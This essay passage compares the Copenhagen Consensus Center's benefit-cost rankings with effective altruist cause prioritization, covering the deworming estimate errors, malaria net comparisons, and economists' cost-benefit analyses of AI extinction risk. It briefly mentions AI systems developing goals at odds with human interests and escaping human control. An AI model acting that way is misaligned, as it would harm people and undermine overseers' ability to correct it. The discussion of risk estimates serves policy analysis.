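They expected the world to spend $2.3 trillion on aid over the fifteen years of the new goals. They assumed that the goals would direct 1 percent of it, or $23 billion, and that each dollar of this money would normally avert 0.001 DALYs, for a total of 23 million. If the Center's advice doubled the effect, it would avert another 23 million. They also assumed that donations for outreach would give the Center a 1 percent chance of changing one of the eight goals, which is a probability of 0.00125 when spread over all the goals. The expected gain is therefore 28,750 DALYs, or 0.022 per dollar of a $1.3 million budget. They estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, averts 20 DALYs for $1,000,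 or 0.02 per dollar.

Every input except the aid total and the budget was a rough assumption. Wiblin and Rönn called both the 1 percent share of aid and the 0.00125 probability a "shot in the dark". They thought the doubling was conservative, because programmes can differ in cost-effectiveness by up to a hundred times. Because the estimate multiplies its inputs, an error in any one of them changes the result in proportion. Halving both the share of aid and the probability would leave 0.0055, about a quarter of the figure for nets, while a 10 percent chance of changing a goal would raise the estimate tenfold. The United Nations eventually adopted 17 goals, which alone would cut the estimate to about 0.010 if the chance of changing one of them was still 1 percent.

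The authors were open about all of this, and said they would not attach a figure per DALY to any recommendation. They had other doubts too. Nobody they spoke to knew who had the most influence over the negotiations, and many other groups were lobbying. The authors also thought less than $1 million was a small budget for assessing dozens of targets in a few months.

Peter Hurford and Andreas Mogensen wrote the full evaluation later that year. Giving What We Can concluded that the Center had a reasonable case. Data on aid spending and testimony from governments and charities suggested that the goals did influence a significant share of aid, and the Center paid more attention to cost-effectiveness than other groups in the process. It still declined to recommend the Center alongside its top charities, for three reasons:

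- The Center was spending too much time on controversial arguments against the cost-effectiveness of climate change mitigation.
- The goals might turn out reasonably well without it.
- Its experts were overconfident about their models and about the future.

Giving What We Can took a "wait and see" position and said it would reconsider if its doubts proved unfounded. The outcome did little to remove those doubts. Lomborg himself told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that governments had ended up promising "everything to everyone".

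In January 2014 Wiblin, by then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the researcher Katja Grace what he had learned about the Copenhagen Consensus Center, which had four or five core staff and an annual budget of $1 million to $2 million. Probably two-thirds of the money for its project on the new goals went on spreading the results. Wiblin thought the Center was useful mostly for gathering evidence for measures that specialists already favoured but that received a small share of the funding, such as nutrition and infectious disease control. He thought its value seldom came from discovering good programmes.

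According to Grace's summary, the Center's method seems sensible because its conclusions are usually plausible, except on climate change. This is modest support for the method. If specialists already favoured the health programmes, ranking them first was not a hard test. Agreement on health also can't show whether the Center's unusual view on climate was right.

### Evidence that the Center influences aid

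Wiblin found many examples of people listening to the Copenhagen Consensus Center, and some of people acting soon after it advised them to, but thought it was hard to show that the advice was the cause. Most of the evidence comes from the Center itself. Its *Impact* page lists two sets of pledges from 2013 that quoted its research on nutrition: $750 million from InterAction, an alliance of American charities, and up to $4.15 billion from donors at meetings hosted by the British government. The Gates Foundation's *Doubling down on food fortification to fortify the future* also cites the Copenhagen ranking, together with the World Bank, to support adding nutrients to food. These quotations show that donors found the research useful, but not whether any of them gave more because of it, since a donor who had already decided to fund nutrition would also have good reason to quote a favourable ratio.

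The evidence from Haiti is better, because it concerns a specific proposal. For the Copenhagen Consensus Center's Haiti project, nutrition researchers at the University of California, Davis studied adding iron and other nutrients to wheat flour. The university reports that the proposal had the highest benefit-cost ratio of the project's 85 policies and that the panel ranked it second, behind reform of the electricity utility. According to the Center's *Our Impact*, President Jovenel Moïse undertook to make fortification compulsory within a year. The Center also quotes an official who, at the launch of a fortification programme in July 2017, said its study had identified fortified flour as one of Haiti's most efficient investments, so someone outside the Center has connected its research with a particular investment. Neither the president's promise nor the speech shows how much fortified flour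 Haitians went on to eat.

### The deworming error

GiveWell at first took published cost-effectiveness figures fairly seriously. That changed in 2011, when its staff spent months checking the *Disease Control Priorities* report's estimate that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY. Only hygiene promotion appeared to be better value. According to GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, the staff corresponded with six scholars before obtaining the spreadsheet behind the figure, and then found five errors in it.

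Nearly all the calculated benefit came from preventing one symptom, a lasting mental impairment that roundworm can cause. In the spreadsheet, about 22 percent of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had this impairment, but the correct share was about 0.23 percent. Someone had read the number of children at risk as the number affected, which overstated the problem twentyfold, and had then applied a count per million children to a group of about 209,000, which overstated it nearly fivefold again. The impairment's severity weight was also wrong. It was 0.463, on a scale where blindness is 0.6 and death is 1, instead of 0.024, because two entries in an earlier table were swapped.

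Correcting all five errors raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, nearly a hundred times the published figure, and the scholars responsible for the estimate confirmed the main mistakes. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic, partly because it left out long-term effects. Its best guess for deworming was $30 to $80 per DALY, which still makes the original figure too optimistic by a factor of 9 to 23. GiveWell and Giving What We Can had both cited the report's deworming estimates. Giving What We Can's *Neglected tropical diseases* later discussed the errors among the things the organization had learned since first writing on the subject.

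The chapter had eighteen authors, and nobody had noticed the problem in five years. GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* argues that cost-effectiveness estimates are too simple, too sensitive to small changes, and too rarely checked against reality. Making them more detailed would leave even fewer people able to check them. GiveWell decided to keep making its own rough estimates but to rely more on good evidence that a programme works.

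Two effective altruists objected in the comments. Carl Shulman pointed out that the report's $3.5 million grant was tiny compared with the billions spent on aid, and proposed paying independent teams to challenge the estimates. Nick Beckstead argued that reading the evidence and then trusting a gut feeling is even less transparent than publishing a flawed calculation. GiveWell agreed with Beckstead on this but doubted that money could make general estimates reliable enough to be the main basis for decisions. Shulman's proposal would probably have caught the deworming errors, but donors still would not have known whether an average for a whole continent applies to one charity in one district.

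GiveWell also gave less weight to the Copenhagen rankings because it thought they relied heavily on cost-effectiveness and paid little attention to track records. In 2012, a year after GiveWell exposed the error, the Copenhagen panel ranked deworming fourth. The panel may not have used the faulty number, because there is a separate argument that children without worms earn more as adults. GiveWell finds this argument promising but uncertain. According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, GiveWell removed deworming from its top charities because of this uncertainty, though it still estimated that the programmes were highly cost-effective.

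### Two estimates for malaria nets

The Center's 2023 malaria paper gives a benefit-cost ratio of 48 for a programme of about $1.1 billion a year. The programme would raise mosquito net coverage ten percentage points above its 2019 level, provide a newer insecticide where mosquitoes resist the old one, and encourage people to use the nets.

GiveWell doesn't publish benefit-cost ratios. It compares each programme with giving the same money in cash to poor households, as the charity GiveDirectly does. By this measure the Against Malaria Foundation averaged 14.8 times the value of cash across eight countries, and the Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive drugs, averaged 17 times across thirteen. One effective altruist converted these multiples into ratios by taking cash transfers to have a benefit-cost ratio of 2.4:

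14.8 × 2.4 = 35.5

17.0 × 2.4 = 40.8

Multiplying GiveWell's multiples by 2.4 doesn't give the value of the nets in dollars, even though the results are close to 48. The 2.4 comes from Kenya, where each dollar of cash transfers raised local output by about $2.40 over 29 months. GiveWell's multiples measure welfare, not output. GiveWell counts how many times a person's consumption doubles and places the value of averting a death on the same scale. An extra $300 doubles the consumption of someone living on $300 a year and makes little difference to someone living on $30,000, but it adds the same amount to output in both cases.

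The Center's benefit-cost ratios depend on the monetary value assigned to a life. GiveWell's estimates imply that about $5,000 can save a life or do equivalent good. At the values in the Center's tuberculosis paper, averting a death for $5,000 would have a ratio of about 20 in 2020 and about 42 in 2030, before discounting. The ratio would rise even if the intervention's cost and effect stayed the same, because the assumed value of a life more than doubles over that decade.

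The two estimates also measure different things. The malaria paper evaluates a large expansion and doesn't account for what other funders would have done anyway. GiveWell estimates the effect of the next donation and tries to account for other funders. Returns normally fall as a programme grows, so the large expansion should have the lower ratio, and the person who converted the figures concluded that 48 is probably too high. That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it while the units differ.

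Effective altruists also tend to trust GiveWell's number more because of the work behind it. Researchers typically write a paper of the Center's kind in a few months, and the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Economist Handbook*, its guide to writing country studies, allows at most 15 to 20 weeks and requires no new data. GiveWell has been revising its estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation since 2012, but the estimate is still disputed. Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2025) proposes corrections that would together cut the foundation's estimated effect by 29 percent. The gap between 48 and 35.5 is 26 percent, so even if the conversion were sound, the gap would be no larger than the disagreement over GiveWell's own figure.

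### Policies that GiveWell has not studied

The Center's list includes three policies that the main effective altruist funders appear not to have supported: online government purchasing, freer trade and secure land ownership, with benefit-cost ratios of 125, 95 and 21. When an effective altruist asked GiveWell about them, it said it had not looked into any of the three. It expected their costs and benefits to depend heavily on the place and the programme. On trade, it would want to know what action could lead a government to lower a tariff, on which goods, and who would gain or lose. It also thought there was a decent chance that its own methods would produce meaningfully different figures.

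GiveWell's question about tariffs points to the main difficulty donors face in using these ratios. The ratio of 95 assumes that a government has decided to open its markets, whereas a donor can only pay for persuasion, which may fail. Lomborg suggested to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that philanthropists could promote trade through opinion articles and research, but the ratio doesn't measure what such a campaign would achieve.

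Effective altruists can estimate that kind of uncertainty. Charity Entrepreneurship estimated that about one in ten charity campaigns to cut salt in food had succeeded, and it still put the cost at about $1 per DALY in Indonesia and $72 in Georgia. A similar calculation for online purchasing would have to account for officials who profit from the present system and have reason to block a new one, and subtract the income that honest local firms lose when prices fall. For land ownership, it may be unclear whether the effect is good or bad. One aid worker in Uganda says that rich people there use formal titles to take land from its rightful owners.

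### Whether to trust Lomborg's organisation

The 2023 papers revived an argument among effective altruists about Lomborg himself. One effective altruist urged readers to be highly sceptical of anything from the Center, saying that official bodies had found him guilty of scientific dishonesty. Another replied with the text of the Danish ruling on *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, which said that the book's scientific message was distorted but that there were not sufficient grounds to conclude that he had misled readers intentionally or through gross negligence. In any case, Lomborg wrote none of the twelve papers, and all of them appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

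Lomborg's defenders added that many critics confuse saying climate change is not the top priority with denying that it is real. An effective altruist who works full-time on climate agreed with Lomborg that governments spend too little on energy research. But this critic objected that Lomborg counts the effect of the Paris climate agreement only up to 2030 and presents it as the whole effect, when the agreement is meant to change the course of emissions over the long run. The same critic thought the Center's work on global health was much better.

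Treating the two subjects separately is reasonable, because different specialists write the papers and readers can check each one. But checking the papers cannot correct for the Center's choice of policies to study, or for how Lomborg presents them afterwards. The Center's campaigning on climate was one reason Giving What We Can had been put off in 2013.

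## AI risk in effective altruism's priorities and in cost-benefit analysis

The Copenhagen panels rank particular proposals, such as a subsidy for malaria drugs. Effective altruists usually begin with cause prioritization, which compares whole problem areas such as malaria, factory farming and the risk from AI. They look for problems that are large, neglected by others, and tractable, meaning that extra money or work would make a difference. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, applies these criteria and has ranked AI risk first since 2016. Its main concern was that powerful AI systems might develop goals at odds with human interests and, at worst, cause human extinction.

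### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours calls its list a "best guess" at which problems score highest, in a text that Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reprints. People can score the criteria by feel, but there is also a precise version, in which the terms multiply:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

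The terms are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose, as an illustration, that solving 1 percent of a problem would avert a million DALYs, that a 1 percent increase in resources would solve 0.1 percent of it, and that the world spends $10 million a year on it. An extra dollar is then an increase of 0.00001 percent, so the result is

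1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 1 DALY per dollar.

If the world already spent $1 billion a year, the same dollar would avert only 0.01 DALYs. This favours problems that few people work on, as long as the other two terms stay the same. But they may not stay the same. People may neglect a problem because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

Lomborg thinks ranking problems is a mistake. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2023), he said one could call death the world's biggest problem, an "undersupply of immortality", but that this makes no sense if nobody knows how to fix it. Stokey described the 2004 round similarly, telling Clement in *Setting Global Priorities* (2004) that "we ranked solutions, not problems."

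This is a good objection to ranking problems by size alone, but the formula also includes tractability. Immortality would have an enormous scale but a tractability close to zero, so the product could be small. The formula is weaker where proposals within one problem differ widely, because a single figure for tractability averages over all of them. For example, Cline's carbon tax of $150 a ton and Mendelsohn's of $2 were both responses to climate change. AI risk is also harder to assess than malaria, where researchers can count deaths, because nobody can observe what percentage of the risk from AI a research programme has removed.

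### How AI risk reached the top

The effective altruist organization 80,000 Hours first concentrated on global health, and later recommended work on pandemics before COVID-19 and on AI before ChatGPT, according to *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* by its co-founder Benjamin Todd. Katja Grace looked into the Copenhagen Consensus Center in 2014 as part of a survey of research on comparing causes. In 2016, 80,000 Hours put AI first. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave about $1.2 million for AI safety research in 2015 and committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

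In June 2025, 80,000 Hours merged its separate categories into a single ranking that included more AI problems. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that more issues had become apparent as AI advanced. It also says the new layout follows the organisation's strategy of helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, so the longer list of AI problems partly reflects what it had decided to work on.

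80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives two examples of the risks it now ranks highest, which are people losing control of autonomous systems and dictators or other groups using AI to concentrate power. AI risk is considered neglected because only about 1,000 people work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and control (containing them if they don't). That number is small compared with the public attention AI receives. If the field's resources doubled, the neglectedness term would halve, and AI risk would need a larger scale or better prospects of progress to keep the same score.

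### What the Center and Lomborg have said about AI

A limited search found no Copenhagen project that assesses AI or any other risk of human extinction. The closest proposal in the global rounds is Cline's value-at-risk carbon tax of 2004, which he designed to limit exposure to very bad climate outcomes.

Lomborg has said little about AI risk beyond telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he would first help people who are dying now. His other remarks on AI concern electricity. In *AI, Energy, and the New Global Arms Race*, from Chicago's Morning Answer, he cautioned against overstating AI's role in rising electricity demand, citing an International Energy Agency estimate that AI will account for only about 10 percent of the increase.

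Lomborg does accept that some dangers could end humanity. In *Climate change is not an 'existential threat'*, an interview on his website, he contrasts climate change, which he considers manageable, with a meteor on course to destroy humanity. He thinks that attention to one danger can lead people to neglect others. When the historian Niall Ferguson said on the Hoover Institution's programme that the preoccupation with climate leads people to underrate pandemics and nuclear war, Lomborg agreed, and blamed the World Health Organization for paying less attention to pandemics before COVID-19. Yet none of the Center's twelve policies of 2023 deals with pandemic preparedness or nuclear war.

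### Whether cost-benefit analysis rules out AI risk

A hypothetical programme shows that cost-benefit analysis can include AI risk even though it relies on the preferences of people alive now, which some effective altruists give as the reason its priorities differ from theirs. The programme also shows that the method need not exclude AI risk for being a small chance of an enormous disaster.

Suppose that $10 billion would cut by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. In expectation it saves 8 million lives. At $100,000 a life, which is the 2004 panel's value for someone with an income of $1,000 a year, the benefit-cost ratio is

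8,000,000 × $100,000 / $10 billion = 80.

| Illustrative programme costing $10 billion | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| Cuts the chance by 0.1 point, no discounting | 80 |
| Same cut, catastrophe ten years away, discounted at 5 percent | 49 |
| Same cut, catastrophe a century away, discounted at 5 percent | 0.6 |
| Cuts the chance by 0.001 point, no discounting | 0.8 |

The discount rate matters much less for AI than it did for the climate taxes assessed in 2004. Discounting has a large effect on harms a century away, but many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a decade or two.

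The example counts only people alive today, so the programme doesn't need the welfare of future people to pass either. Including later generations would raise the ratio, possibly by a huge factor. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, sets out the philosophical disagreement about whether to count them. On what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the total view, extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On person-affecting views, it harms the people who die, but nobody is harmed by never being born. Leigh prefers the total view and thinks ordinary discount rates are unsuitable for lives, pointing out that a rate of 5 percent a year would make Christopher Columbus worth more than everyone alive today combined.

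A bigger obstacle is the 2004 panel's practice of leaving proposals unranked when it had too little information, as it did with Eichengreen's untried bond scheme. A programme to make AI safer would probably have gone unranked for the same reason. Stokey wrote in her individual commentary on the 2004 ranking, which Clement quotes, that civil war, financial instability and poor governance were important problems with few convincing proposals. Many economists might describe AI risk the same way.

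The panel still gave weight to the danger of collapse. Clement reports that it ranked HIV/AIDS control first even though free trade had a higher benefit-cost ratio. Stokey explained that the epidemic could cause some countries "to more or less collapse" within five to ten years, whereas a delay in freeing trade would not be a disaster. Members who reasoned this way about HIV could have applied the same reasoning to AI if they had believed the threat was real.

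The panel never had to decide on AI, because nobody put an AI proposal before it. It had picked its ten challenges from a list of 32 problems in autumn 2003. According to The Economist, the choice was somewhat controversial, mainly because of what it left out. Stokey later agreed that women's issues had deserved more attention. The 2008 round included a paper on women, so the organisers could add a topic when they saw a case for it.

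The choice of topics is therefore the immediate reason AI risk is missing from the 2004 ranking. In the Center's recent work, the choice of topics is harder to separate from the demand for information. Lomborg told the Hoover Institution that the Center now starts from things people know how to fix, which rules out most speculative proposals before any panel sees them.

### What economists have estimated

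Economists and philosophers have applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to risks of this kind since the Copenhagen panels began. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner used the value of a life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid them. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Posner as a precedent for their calculation, which covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

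Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from Toby Ord, who puts the chance over the next century at 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent and constant over time, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in the next decade is about 1.85 percent. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

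They then consider a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and, they believe, cut the risk by at least 0.1 points. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and with ten years of discounting at 7 percent, the benefit is

181,500 × $7 million / 1.07^10 = $646 billion,

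a ratio of about 1.6. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic, which would raise the ratio to about 8. (They say only that it is over 5.) With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate as well, it is just over 20.

These assumptions are cautious in some respects. The calculation ignores deaths outside the United States, and about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive. But the ratio is for the whole set, and of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. The AI spending could therefore be far better or far worse value than the average.

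The high value placed on an American life also makes the result hard to compare with a Copenhagen ratio. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, it saves 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 each. GiveWell's figure for the best health charities is about $5,000. So the programme can be an excellent use of American public money and still cost more per life saved than those charities, unless future generations count as well.

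In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) looks at AI alone and asks what share of national income should go to reducing the risk. He starts from a 1 percent chance of extinction in about a decade. In his baseline case, spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values an American life at $10 million, discounts at about 1 percent a year and gives future generations no weight. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If future people count as much as one extra generation the size of the present population, it rises to 29.5 percent.

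Since all of these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The extinction risk, for example, was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. In 33.1 percent of the runs, optimal spending was zero because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

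Jones's condition for spending anything is that the benefit-cost ratio for the first dollar is above 1, and in his baseline it is about 3. A risk can therefore justify spending a large share of national income even if the return per dollar is modest. A Copenhagen panel ranking by return per dollar could accept all of Jones's assumptions and still place AI risk well below malaria control. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the ratio would fall to about 0.3 and the spending would not be worthwhile.

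In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Growiec and Prettner reach a stronger conclusion, estimating that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even at the computer scientist Yann LeCun's very low estimates of the risk. But they assume that this spending would remove the risk entirely. Jones allows for spending that may not work, which is one reason he finds cases where the right amount to spend is zero.

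Cost-benefit analyses differ on how much risk is worth taking to develop AI, depending on the benefits they assume. Growiec and Prettner find that if AI raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, developing it would be worthwhile only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28 percent. Jones found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered death rates.

### Guessing at the probabilities

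An obvious objection to all these calculations is that the probabilities are guesses. Ord gets his 10 percent for AI by multiplying two judgments, a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20 percent chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. Some researchers reject the premise. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) calls claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious and the reckless expansion of computing in the race for AGI a bigger threat.

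Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates don't have to be accurate, because it is often enough that a risk exceeds some low value. This is a reasonable defence of their estimates of the danger, but the benefit-cost ratio depends just as much on how much the spending would reduce that danger. To support their figure of 0.1 percentage points, they ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the figure means but gives little reason to believe it.

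If the illustrative programme's risk reduction is overestimated by a factor of 100, its true benefit-cost ratio is 0.8 instead of 80. The published estimate for deworming was wrong by nearly that much, even though data on infected children were available. Nobody has comparable data for AI. Pandemics are better documented, so the argument for preventing them doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad in a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would justify spending up to $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

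Weak evidence doesn't justify treating the probability as zero, however. If a panel leaves a proposal unranked, the proposal gets nothing from the imaginary budget, just as if the panel had judged it worthless. Leigh similarly argues that economists who abandon cost-benefit analysis of extinction risk because they can't specify the probabilities give up a disciplined way of weighing the loss. But this argument applies equally to any speculative scheme whose promoter describes a large enough disaster, so a panel still needs some reason to think that a particular programme would work.

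Analysts could work out how effective the programme would have to be. At $100,000 a life and without discounting, the $10 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in 80,000. To save lives as cheaply as GiveWell's figure of $5,000, it would have to cut the chance by one in 4,000. Specialists could then debate whether a specific programme of research or regulation is likely to do that well. Their answers would still be guesses, but the members of the 2004 panel also used their own judgment to correct the ratios.
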